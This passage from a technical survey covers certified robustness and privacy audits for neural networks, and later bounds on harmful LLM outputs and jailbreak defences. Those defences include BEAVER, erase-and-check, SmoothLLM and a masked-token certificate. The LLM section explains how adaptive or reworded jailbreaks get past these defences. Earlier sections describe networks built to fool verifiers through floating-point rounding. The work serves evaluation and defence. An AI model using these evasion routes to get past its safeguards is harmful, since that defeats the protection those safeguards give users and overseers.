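A certificate for one network remains valid even if other seeds would have produced different results. Variation between seeds matters when researchers compare training methods, and Le and Cao found 11 papers that reported improvements of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. It also matters when a developer trains many networks and keeps the one with the most certificates. On the Mars photographs, the networks that did best on one half of the test images did not reliably do best on the other half.

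### Randomized smoothing

In another approach, the designers add the noise themselves, which is also the main advantage of DP-SGD. In 2019, Lécuyer and other researchers introduced PixelDP, which applies differential privacy directly by treating two slightly different images like two neighbouring datasets. The noise makes it hard to tell which of the two images the network received, so the average score of each class must be nearly the same for both.

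Suppose the right class has an average score of p and every other class at most 1 − p. After a change covered by an (ε, δ) guarantee, the right class still has at least (p − δ)/e^ε, and every other class has at most e^ε(1 − p) + δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the right class is certain to stay ahead if p is above 90.3%. According to *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), this guarantee requires noise with a standard deviation σ of 2.54 times the size of the largest change covered, so the certificate covers changes of up to 0.39σ. Size here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

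PixelDP can also add the noise inside the network, but this requires a limit on how much a pixel change can alter the values at that point, just as DP-SGD requires clipping. Yan and colleagues tried adding noise after the first attention block of a vision transformer, where they had no such limit. The network learned to compensate for the noise, and its accuracy stayed the same at every noise level, but they could not certify its robustness. They did get certificates when they added the noise before the first attention block, after a layer whose effect they could limit.

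Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and others also published in 2019, adds Gaussian noise directly to the pixels and uses the exact shape of the noise. The smoothed classifier runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If a noisy copy gets that answer with probability p, no change shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

Gaussian differential privacy gives a short proof. A change of length ℓ shifts the centre of the noise by μ = ℓ/σ standard deviations. An event with probability p before the shift has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − μ) afterwards. The answer keeps its majority as long as this bound is above one half, which is true when μ is below Φ⁻¹(p). Multiplying this limit by σ gives R. With p = 90.3%, R is 1.3σ, more than three times the result of the PixelDP calculation.

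The formula makes no assumptions about the network, so it works for networks of any size. But nobody can calculate p exactly, so testers estimate it from samples. Suppose σ is 0.25, pixel values are between 0 and 1, and all 10,000 noisy copies of an image get the same answer. With 99.9% confidence, p is then at least 0.001^(1/10,000), or 99.93%. Φ⁻¹ of this is 3.2, so R is 0.8. No image can get a larger radius from this many samples, however robust the classifier is. With 100,000 samples, the limit is 0.95, and with a million it is 1.09. The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately, so among 10,000 certificates about ten could be wrong.

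Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, report results for plain smoothing on CIFAR-10. Expressed as upper bounds on the share of images that an attacker can break, they are:

| Length of the change | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.7% | 34.8% |
| 0.25 | 39.8% | 45.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.6% | 58.7% |
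| 0.75 | 73.9% | 67.6% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 76.8% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 90.7% |

With σ = 0.25, the bound rises from 73.9% to 100% between lengths of 0.75 and 1.0, which is consistent with the sampling limit. More noise raises the limit but lowers accuracy on unaltered images by ten percentage points.

Smoothing does much worse when the threat model limits each pixel separately. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 gives a change with a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3072, or 1.74. A smoothing certificate therefore needs a radius of at least 1.74 to cover r = 8/255. Even with σ = 0.5, plain smoothing certifies only 9.3% of images at a radius of 1.5, whereas AD-CERT certifies 35.84% at r = 8/255.

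The problem grows with the size of the image. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 numbers, so the same r corresponds to a length of 12.2. With 10,000 unanimous samples, σ would have to be at least 3.8, which is almost four times the full range from black to white. Noise that large would obscure the picture. Theorems published in 2020 show that other noise distributions have essentially the same problem.

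### Whether small pixel changes are the right threat

Someone who uploads a picture to a website with an automatic filter can set every pixel value, so H(r) is meaningful for that attacker. An attacker in front of a camera can wear a mask, put a sticker on a road sign or stand at an unusual angle, but can't adjust individual pixels by 3%. Neither bound applies to this attacker, because the attacks behind the lower bound require control over individual pixels, and stickers and masks change pixels far more than the proofs allow.

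The adversarially trained teacher's failure rate of at least 58% still holds if attackers can edit the image freely, but the student's upper bound of 64.2% applies only if they change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can exceed that limit wherever a dark area meets a bright one.

Some of the competition problems describe more realistic changes. One set covers a camera that moves inside a room, but the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, much less than the vibration of a moving robot. Another set joins a digit classifier to a second network that produces slanted versions of each digit. The proof then covers every slanted digit that the second network can produce, which may not include all those that people write. Problems about text use a box around the numerical representations of a sentence and its rewordings, and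 a proof for the box doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside it.

Specifications capture the real danger better when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. The collision-avoidance networks in the competition take five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation and recommend a turn. Each specification covers a range of flight situations, and a proof holds for every situation in that range. Nobody can write down the set of all photographs that show a stop sign, so specifications for image classifiers instead use a small box around each test image, which verifiers can handle.

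## When an attack contradicts a proof

A lower bound can't exceed an upper bound if both are valid for the same harm quantity. If the lower bound is higher, there is a mistake in the code, the proof, the audit or the match between them. Researchers who have only one of the two bounds can't make this check. A proven ε of 3 stays the same whether or not the program does what the proof assumes, and an audit result of 5 wouldn't indicate a mistake without a proven bound to compare it with.

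The check catches only errors larger than the gap between the true ε and the attack's lower bound. If a bug raises the true ε from 2 to 4 and the best attack shows 1.5, the lower bound is still below the claimed 2 and the check misses the bug. Tight audits are therefore useful even for algorithms whose ε is already well known.

Auditors first have to rule out chance, which may explain Annamalai and De Cristofaro's lower bound of 1.37 against a proven ε of 1. They can require much higher confidence without lowering the bound very much. With no false alarms in N runs, going from 95% to 99.9999999% confidence raises the upper limit on the false positive rate from 3/N to 20.7/N, which lowers the bound on ε by ln(20.7/3), or about 1.9.

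### A privacy claim that failed its audit

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited backpropagation clipping, a new private training method with open-source code. The method seemed to outperform the state of the art by a factor of 30. Its developers claimed an ε of 0.21 for a model that recognizes handwritten digits, but the audit gave a lower bound of 2.79, with 99.9999999% confidence. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 0.21 means that an attacker's detection rate can be at most 1.23 times the false alarm rate. In the audit, the detection rate was at least 16 times the false alarm rate.

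An audit of this kind tests the program as a whole, so it shows that the claim is false but not which line of the code or step of the proof is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues write that errors in both are surprisingly common and can be very hard to detect. A reviewer of the proof may never see the code, and ordinary software tests don't help much, because a model trained with too little noise runs normally and is usually more accurate.

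### Shuffled batches

Sometimes the proof is correct and the code does what its developers intended, but the proof covers a different procedure from the one the code runs. Developers often report the ε for independent (Poisson) sampling even though their programs use shuffled batches of equal size, which are faster.

In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues measured how much this matters. They began with a simplified procedure without a neural network, in which each record is a number between −1 and 1. The program sums each batch, adds Gaussian noise and publishes the result.

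Fixed batch sizes help the attacker here. Suppose batches hold 100 records and every record except the target is −1. Before noise is added, every batch sums to −100 except the one with the target, which sums to −98 if the target is +1 and −99 if it has been blanked out. The attacker knows the ordinary sum and can look for the batch that differs. With Poisson sampling, the batch size would vary by about 10 in either direction, which would obscure a difference of 1 or 2.

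Annamalai and colleagues took the noise levels, batch counts and numbers of passes through the data from two papers on private image classifiers and language models. They tested 101 combinations, each with ten million observations, and found a substantial violation in about two-thirds of them. The largest for each dataset were:

| Dataset | Reported ε | Lower bound with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
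| Persona-Chat (conversations) | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Places-365 (photographs) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 6.24 | 6.39 |

These audits used the published settings but not the published models or their code. The lower bounds hold for an attacker who controls every gradient, and the accounting allows for the same attacker. Like many audits, these chose the threshold on the same observations that gave the error rates, which might explain the small excess for CIFAR-10. It can't explain the excess for MNLI, because setting aside half of the observations to choose the threshold would lower the bound by only about 0.7.

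The violations also appear in real training. An attack on a small network trained on clothing images, with batches of 100 and a reported ε of 1, gave a lower bound of 3.46. The attacker inserted gradients for the target and for the last record in each batch. An attacker who could insert only the target's gradient never got a lower bound above the reported ε, so an audit limited to that attacker would have missed the violations. With batches of 1,000, the stronger attacker found only small violations, and only in some settings.

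Nobody has a tight upper bound for shuffling, but a loose one is easy to derive. Suppose we tell the attacker which batch contains the record in each pass, so the record takes part in exactly one known step per pass. The MNLI settings have 50 passes and σ = 0.73, so the attacker has to tell apart two bell curves whose centers are √50/0.73 = 9.7 standard deviations apart. For δ = 0.00001, this corresponds to an ε of about 87. The true ε with shuffling is therefore between 12.7 and 87 for these settings, whereas the reported value was 3.

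Shuffling can also go wrong. Some programs shuffle only within a small buffer because the dataset is too large for memory, and others cut the data into batches before shuffling the batches, so the same records always stay together. On a set of 10,000 shopping records with a reported ε of 0.1, full shuffling gave a lower bound of 0.09. Shuffling within buffers of 1,000 gave 0.29, and shuffling whole batches gave 1.00. A search of public code on GitHub found about 290 files that shuffle whole batches and 10,800 that shuffle before batching. These programs were for ordinary training, which has no privacy guarantee to break, but developers often build private training on top of such code.

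### Replaced records

An attack's lower bound can also exceed a proof's upper bound when the code, the proof and the audit are all correct. This happened when Pradhan and colleagues tested how well a record's contents are protected, because the reported ε covered only adding or removing a record.

Clipping explains why replacing a record can reveal more than adding one. Adding a record moves the sum of the gradients by at most C. If the attacker instead replaces a record whose gradient has length C with one whose gradient is the exact opposite, the sum moves by 2C, while the noise stays the same. For one step with σ = 4 and no sampling, the two bell curves are 0.25 standard deviations apart when a record is added and 0.5 apart when it is replaced. With δ = 0.00001, the first distance gives an ε of about 0.93 and the second about 2.0. An audit by replacement that found an ε of 1.5 would exceed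 the first bound without contradicting it, because that bound doesn't cover replacement.

Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so the general rule for k records applies with k = 2. That rule doubles ε but also raises δ, so the factor for ε at a fixed δ can be slightly more than two, as in this example. Pradhan and colleagues recommend calculating ε for replacement directly, which gives a tighter bound than the rule. Their strongest audits came close to that bound.

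In one experiment, Pradhan and colleagues retrained the last layer of an image classifier on 500 images. An attack exceeded the reported ε even though the attacker could only swap one image and see the finished model. The attack worked best when each image appeared in many of the training steps. With a network trained from scratch on shopping records, only attackers who inserted gradients exceeded the reported ε. Developers who want to protect the contents of records can keep their code and their proof, but they have to report a different ε or add more noise.

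### Rounding

Most proofs about neural networks treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. The order of additions can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed at once, so the same network may compute slightly different functions on different machines.

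*No Soundness in the Real World* presents networks whose hidden behaviour appears only in certain computing environments. One of them classifies 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. Ten configurations of well-known verifiers were tested on four such networks, and two of the networks were wrongly certified by all ten. One of those two never misbehaved in any of the eight environments tested, although other orders of addition would make it do so. The other misbehaves whenever it runs at the wrong precision. The paper attributes the false certifications more to the order of operations and the differences between environments than to the size of the rounding errors. Running the verifier at higher precision therefore doesn't solve the problem, since the deployed network still rounds.

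These networks were built to deceive, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also looked for false certificates in networks trained in good faith. These certificates use a Lipschitz constant K, a limit on how fast the right class's lead over another class can change as the image changes. If the lead is larger than K × r, no change of length r can eliminate it. For example, a lead of 2 with K = 5 is enough for r = 0.3, because the lead can shrink by at most 1.5. K usually overstates how fast the lead changes, which leaves a safety margin that might also cover rounding.

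It doesn't always. Murray found false certificates for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the certifier was a formally verified program that made no rounding errors of its own. Its proof of correctness assumed that the network doesn't round either. The changes that refuted the certificates were tiny, and their size depended on the precision at which the network ran:

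| Precision | Length of the changes |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| 32-bit | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

At the values of r that researchers normally use for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search at 32-bit precision found no false certificate for any test image. Murray then tampered with the weights to magnify the rounding errors about a million times, while leaving the calculation in real numbers almost unchanged. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. It found 204 such cases for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of its certificates.

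The repair is to require a lead larger than K × r + E, where E is a proven limit on the effect of rounding, both for the image itself and for every allowed alteration of it. If E were 0.6 in the example above, the lead of 2 would no longer be enough. The new check rejects all the certificates that the searches had refuted. It also rejects some that are probably correct, which raises the upper bound on the share of images that an attacker can break:

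| Dataset | r | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding partly measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 20.5% | 21.5% | 20.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 64.1% | 83.0% | 72.5% |

The last column shows the results when E is tightened using a more precise run of the network on each test image, which developers can do before release. At 64-bit precision, including the rounding does not reduce the number of images certified. At 16-bit precision, the check certifies no images, which is a serious limitation because many large models run at 16 bits or fewer.

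Murray lists α,β-CROWN, the winner of the verification competition, among the tools that assume real arithmetic throughout. Its certificates for ordinary networks are probably right at the usual values of r, where rounding errors are tiny compared with r. But that judgement depends on trusting whoever trained the network, so a company that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust can't rely on it.

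### Verifiers with bugs

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. If a verifier wrongly declares an image robust, a strong attack may expose the error, but if the attack fails, people may accept the wrong answer. In the verification competition, for example, the organizers have assumed that no counterexample exists if no tool finds one.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build test problems whose answers they know in advance. In one design, the correct class's score is a positive constant plus terms of the form ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b larger than c. Since ReLU never decreases, these terms are never negative. Every other class scores 0, so the correct class always scores highest. Verifiers that analyse each ReLU separately may still fail to prove this.

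Another design computes the exact distance to the nearest misclassified image. Setting r just below that distance gives a problem that is barely robust, and setting it above gives one that isn't robust. The second kind exposed a bug in a popular verifier, whose name Troxell and colleagues withhold. The verifier has to rule out every class the image could be misclassified as, but one of its routines returned only the result for the last class it checked. If misclassification was possible for an earlier class but not for the last one, the verifier declared the image robust. The developers have since fixed the bug.

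On 225 problems that were supposed to be robust, five verifiers made the opposite mistake eight times in total, claiming counterexamples where there were none. These mistakes are less dangerous because anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. Many were due to numerical tolerances. In some of these problems, r was 99.9% of the exact distance, which was itself computed by an optimization program with limited precision. Another 22 problems were labeled robust because a numerical search found no counterexample, so their labels are very likely correct but not certain.

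### Canaries for robustness

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) apply the canary method from privacy to image classifiers. They pick 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing ones that a small change would probably push into another class, and replace each label with the most plausible wrong one. After training, they keep the canaries whose wrong labels the network has learned. They then look for a small change to each image that makes the network predict the original label.

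With adversarial training, they succeeded for 91% of these canaries at r = 8/255, while a comparable attack succeeded on 37% of ordinary images. For networks with certificates, they compared the certified radii:

| Training method | Mean radius, ordinary images | Mean radius, canaries | Canaries tested | Successes within the certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 0.449 | 0.061 | 234 | 0 |
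| CROWN-IBP | 0.0459 | 0.0090 | 164 | 0 |

The audit therefore did not invalidate any certificate. The small radii are evidence that canaries sit close to a decision boundary, or at least that the certifier can prove little about them. Neither is surprising when the network has learned to classify an image of a cat as a dog, because training on thousands of correctly labelled cats pushes it toward the opposite answer.

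In privacy, a canary gives a lower bound on ε because the definition covers every possible dataset, including those with strange records. The harm quantity for a classifier, H(r), covers only one trained network and ordinary test images with their true labels. Changing the training labels produces a different network, and Jung and Szyller state that the attacker in their threat model can't change them. A successful attack on a canary also makes the network give the right answer, since the picture still shows a cat. The 91% is therefore a lower bound on the share of these mislabelled images that a small change can flip, but not on H(r) for the network a developer would release.

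Canaries can still expose a faulty certifier, because a certificate has to hold for any network and any image. But these canaries are a weak test. To contradict a certificate, the attack had to succeed within an average distance of 0.061 under smoothing, and about 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries had a certified radius of zero, which no attack can contradict. An auditor looking for false certificates would do better to search for images that have a large certified radius and lie close to a decision boundary.

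## Language models: bounds on harmful responses and jailbreaks

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Let p(x) be the probability that the response to a prompt x is harmful. For an attacker who can write any prompt in a set A, the harm quantity is the worst case,

H = sup { p(x) : x in A }.

Researchers can now bound p(x) from both sides for a single prompt. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, give lower bounds on H. The upper bounds on H either cover only a small part of what an attacker could write or depend on assumptions about how attacks behave.

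### Both bounds from one tree

A language model writes one token at a time. One run of the network, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The possible responses form a tree that branches at every token. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful responses would give p(x) exactly, but the tree is far too large to search in full.

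Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, get bounds from a small part of the tree. Their program, also called BEAVER, starts with an empty response that has a probability of 100% and counts as unresolved. It then works as follows:

1. Pick the most probable unresolved response.
2. If the response is unfinished, run one forward pass and replace it with its possible continuations, which share its probability among them.
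3. If the response is complete, let an automatic judge label it harmful or harmless.
4. Repeat until every unresolved response has a probability below a chosen tolerance, such as 0.001, or the budget runs out.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a stranger's phone number. The first forward pass gives "No" a probability of 75% and "Sure" 15%, and spreads the other 10% over many openings. The second pass splits the 75% for "No" into 70% for a response that ends there and 5% for longer continuations. The judge labels the bare "No" harmless. The third pass splits the 15% for "Sure" into 5% for a continuation with the phone number and 10% for others. The judge can label the branch with the phone number harmful immediately, because no later words can undo the leak.

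| After this step | Harmful | Harmless | Unresolved | p(x) lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% and 100% |
| Judging "No" | 0% | 70% | 30% | 0% and 30% |
| Splitting "Sure" and judging the leak | 5% | 70% | 25% | 5% and 30% |

A single construction gives both bounds, as with Archimedes' polygons, and the gap between them equals the unresolved probability. Neither bound needs a confidence level or an analysis of the network's layers.

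Taking the most probable response first reaches the tolerance in the fewest forward passes. Any method that opens one response per pass must open every unfinished response whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER opens no others. To save memory, the program drops the least probable continuations and counts their probability as unresolved, which keeps the bounds valid.

### How many prompts BEAVER settles

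Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combines a request with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. They call a prompt risky if p(x) is above 10% and safe otherwise. The table combines the results for all five models, so each task has 1,500 verdicts.

| Task | Longest response | Risky | Safe | Unsettled | Forward passes per prompt | Time per prompt |
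|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking email addresses | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 19 | 3.5 s |
| Writing insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1,139 | 133 s |
| Writing toxic text | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 538 | 123 s |

BEAVER certified 43% of the prompts about email addresses as safe, but only about 14% of the prompts in each of the other tasks. Two of the five models account for 216 of the 218 safe verdicts on toxicity.

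The average gap between the lower and upper bounds was at most 4.3 percentage points for email addresses and between 22 and 39 points for toxicity. For example, the average toxicity bounds were 9% and 32% for Qwen3-4B, and 68% and 97% for Gemma-3-12B. These intervals are wide, but they don't overlap, so Gemma is more toxic than Qwen on average on these prompts.

On toxicity, BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as a sampling method did with the same budget. The factor was only 1.2 for insecure code, and for email addresses the number of prompts certified as risky differed between the two methods by at most one per model.

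The factor of 7.6 also depends on an unusual way of using samples. The sampling method draws whole responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. When a model can phrase its answer in millions of ways, even a hundred harmful samples may have a total probability near zero. The usual statistical method is to count the harmful samples instead. The budget of 2,500 forward passes is enough for at least 78 responses of 32 tokens. If 16 of these are harmful, p(x) is at least 13% with 95% confidence, and the prompt is risky. If none are, p(x) is at most 3.8%, and the prompt is safe. Counting would therefore probably have classified many of the prompts that the sampling method left undecided, with a small chance of error for each.

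BEAVER's bounds don't have that chance of error, and BEAVER can also find rarer responses. If a single harmful response has a probability of 0.5%, 78 samples will miss it about two times in three, but a search with a tolerance of 0.001 will find it unless the budget runs out first. Rounding still causes small differences in the computed probabilities, which changed 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts when Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run with the same settings.

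### Long answers and refusals

Certifying a prompt as safe is harder than certifying it as risky. BEAVER can certify a prompt as risky once it finds harmful responses with a total probability above 10%, but to certify it as safe, it must resolve at least 90% of the probability as harmless. The judge can also label an unfinished response harmful but not harmless, because a response that starts harmlessly can still become harmful.

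This gets much worse as responses get longer. Suppose a model always refuses, but chooses between two equally likely wordings at every token. After ten tokens, each version of the refusal has a probability of 1/1,024, which is below the tolerance of 0.001. BEAVER stops there, after 1,023 forward passes, with bounds of 0% and 100%, although the true value is 0%. An email address leaves far less choice of wording, which helps explain why that task went so well.

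Lowering the tolerance helps slowly. For Qwen3-4B, each tenfold reduction took five to seven times as many forward passes:

| Tolerance | Gap, insecure code | Forward passes | Gap, toxicity | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39 points | 219 | 27 points | 82 |
| 0.001 | 25 points | 1,161 | 22 points | 561 |
| 0.0001 | 15 points | 6,126 | 18 points | 4,068 |

An answer of several hundred tokens is too long to analyze unless the model has very little choice of wording. The lower bound for 32-token responses also holds for longer ones, because a response that is toxic after 32 tokens stays toxic as it continues. The upper bound does not carry over, because later tokens may be toxic.

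Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, have the same problem on a larger scale. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains from two such models and bounded only the answer that followed each chain. One model's chains ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request 301 times, but BEAVER certified only one of the answers that followed as safe. For the other model, it certified 45 of 103. For 7 of 10 toxicity prompts, the verdict on the second model was risky after some chains and safe after others. Bounding p(x) for a reasoning model therefore requires sampling chains as well, so the bound again holds only at a stated confidence level.

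Developers can tighten the bounds by restricting how the model samples tokens. The main results are for temperature 1, at which the model samples from its unaltered probabilities. With a temperature of 0.7 and sampling limited to the most probable tokens, the average gap for Qwen3-4B on insecure code fell from 25 points to 1, and the number of unsettled prompts fell from 144 to 9. These tighter bounds hold for users of an online service who can't change the settings, but not for people who download the model and change them.

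### What the judge decides

BEAVER bounds the probability that the judge flags a response, which may differ from the probability that the response is harmful. If the judge in the phone number example failed to flag harmful responses with a total probability of 4%, the true probability of harm could be as high as 34%, not 30%.

The email judge checks for any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a failed energy company's emails. This specification is exact, but it also flags a model that guesses an address from the person's name. The code judge looks for known insecure patterns, so code with an unlisted flaw passes. The toxicity judge is a neural network that scores text from 0 to 1 and flags scores of at least 0.5. In an earlier test with 318 prompts, raising that threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of prompts counted as risky for one model from 243 to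 201.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* takes a related approach, but only its lower bound on the probability of a harmful response is certain. It computes this bound by searching for harmful responses and adding up their probabilities, using the network's internal activity to favour branches that resemble harmful answers. The upper bound comes from ordinary sampling. In one test, the lower bound was about 4 in 10 million and the upper bound was 5.2%. Someone who repeated that prompt might need up to 2.5 million tries on average to get a flagged response. Most of the judges in these tests were lists of three words, so a flagged response wasn't necessarily useful to a criminal.

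Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented this method and ran it with the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. It certified 6 to 20 prompts as risky, compared with 8 to 47 for BEAVER, and it can't certify any as safe. But the method is designed for harm so rare that sampling never finds it, and a 10% threshold doesn't test that.

### From one prompt to all prompts

Verdicts on individual prompts also bound the share of risky prompts in the larger collection they were sampled from. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 toxicity prompts at random from 5,000. For Qwen3-4B, BEAVER certified 54 of the 300 as risky, so with 97.5% confidence at least 14% of the collection is risky. It certified 142 as safe, and the other 158, which include the 54 risky ones, give an upper limit of about 58%.

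Gemma's average lower bound of 68% on toxicity means that at least one prompt reaches 68%, so H, the worst case over all prompts, is at least 68%. The only upper bound is 100%, because nobody can examine every prompt. To get an upper bound below 100%, researchers add a defence to the model and restrict A to prompts that differ from a known harmful request in some limited way.

Erase-and-check, which Kumar and others introduced in 2023, does this for text added to the end of a request. It needs a filter that flags harmful prompts. The defence runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. With F = 1 for a flag and F = 0 otherwise, the defence computes

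G(x) = max { F(x without its last i tokens) : i = 0, 1, …, d }.

If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request P, one of the shortened versions is P itself, so G is at least F(P) whatever the added tokens are. If the filter flags 95% of the plain requests in a test set, at most 5% of them can get through with any such ending.

The argument for erase-and-check is a proof, although *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as merely empirical. The proof treats the filter as a black box and covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't cover changes to the request itself.

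The proof requires far more checks when the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt. For an added ending of up to 20 tokens, 21 checks are enough, but covering five added tokens scattered through a prompt of 50 would take about 2.4 million. More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, 21 checks could block up to 21% of harmless prompts.

### SmoothLLM and the fragile attack

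*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents SmoothLLM, a defence that adapts randomized smoothing from images to text. It makes N copies of a prompt, changes some randomly chosen characters in each, and gets the model's response to every copy. A judge labels each response as harmful or harmless, and SmoothLLM returns a response that has the majority label. The idea is that many attacks depend on an odd string of characters that stops working after a few typos.

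The certificate turns this idea into an assumption. An attack string is k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change. Let α be the probability that a single copy resists the attack. This is at least the probability that k or more of the random changes fall within the attack string. The defence works if at least half of the copies resist, which has the probability

Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over all t from N/2 to N,

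where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) gives the example of a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character attack string. SmoothLLM changes 24 characters of the prompt, about 10 of them in the attack string. With k = 6, the probability that at least six changes fall in the string is 97.8%. With ten copies of the prompt, the defence then fails about twice in 100 million prompts.

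That number is only as good as the assumption, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested on two models with 7 billion parameters. The success rate of the attacks fell gradually as more characters changed, and did not drop to zero. For one model and one type of attack, they fitted the curve

success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

Because of the last term, the curve stays above 1.3% however large k is. They therefore weaken the assumption to allow an attack to succeed with a small probability, at most s (ε in their notation), after k or more changes. The curve falls below 5% at k = 6, so they set s to 0.05. This lowers the bound on α from 97.8% to 92.9%, and the formula then gives a failure rate of about 2 in 100,000.

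The formula is correct if s holds for the attack string in question, but the experiment measured an average over many strings, and the fitted curve doesn't show how survival varies among them. If every string survives typos 5% of the time, the average is 5% and a majority vote among ten copies almost always stops the attack. The average is also 5% if one string in 20 survives any typos and the others never do. The strings that survive get past the vote every time, so the failure rate is 5%, about 2,000 times higher than the formula gives.

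The bigger difficulty is that s comes from existing attacks, so it doesn't limit what a new one could do. Someone who knows about SmoothLLM can look for prompts that survive typos, and prompts in plain English usually do. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the altered copies, and note that a sturdier type of attack would need a larger k. Their result is best read as a forecast for attacks like those they tested. The original certificate is a valid upper bound only for k-unstable attacks, which are by definition the ones that typos defeat.

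### A certificate for edited tokens

Cheng and colleagues avoid assumptions about the attack. Their defence hides a random selection of the prompt's tokens from the model and asks whether the rest looks like a request to refuse. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. Suppose the prompt has n tokens, each copy shows m of them, and the attacker has edited R. A copy shows none of the edited tokens with probability

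ρ = C(n − R, m) / C(n, m).

The edits can't affect such a copy. In the worst case, they reverse the answer for all the others. Let a be the share of copies that lead to a refusal before the edits and b the share that don't. The proof concludes that the refusal is safe if

a − b > 2 − 2ρ.

However, the theorem itself states the condition as a − b > 1 − 2ρ, which is easier to meet and is wrong. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, each copy shows seven of them, and an attacker edits one. Only 30% of the copies hide the edited token. If that token reverses the answer in every copy where it is visible, 70% of the copies vote to comply and the attack succeeds. Yet with ρ = 0.3, the stated condition would certify the prompt whenever a − b is above 0.4.

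Under the condition from the proof, ρ has to be above one half even if every copy initially leads to a refusal. This limits the number of edits that the defence can certify:

| Tokens visible | Reported median number of certified edits | Most edits the proof allows | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
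| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend showing the model 70% of the tokens, but at that level the proof doesn't certify even one edit. Certifying six edits would mean hiding 90% of the prompt, and the model then scores only slightly above the 25% it would get by guessing on the knowledge test.

The defence may still be useful. With 70% of the tokens visible, the success rate of a standard attack on Llama-3-8B fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. But this result covers only one attack, and the upper bound is again 100%.

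### Rephrased requests

Even a correct limit on edited tokens would not cover the most obvious attack, which is rewording the request. Rewording a 15-token request can change most of its tokens, and putting it inside a story adds hundreds. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 published attacks in an overview, and 23 of them work on the prompt as a whole rather than on single tokens.

A certificate for one wording covers only the texts close to it, and nobody can list all the wordings.

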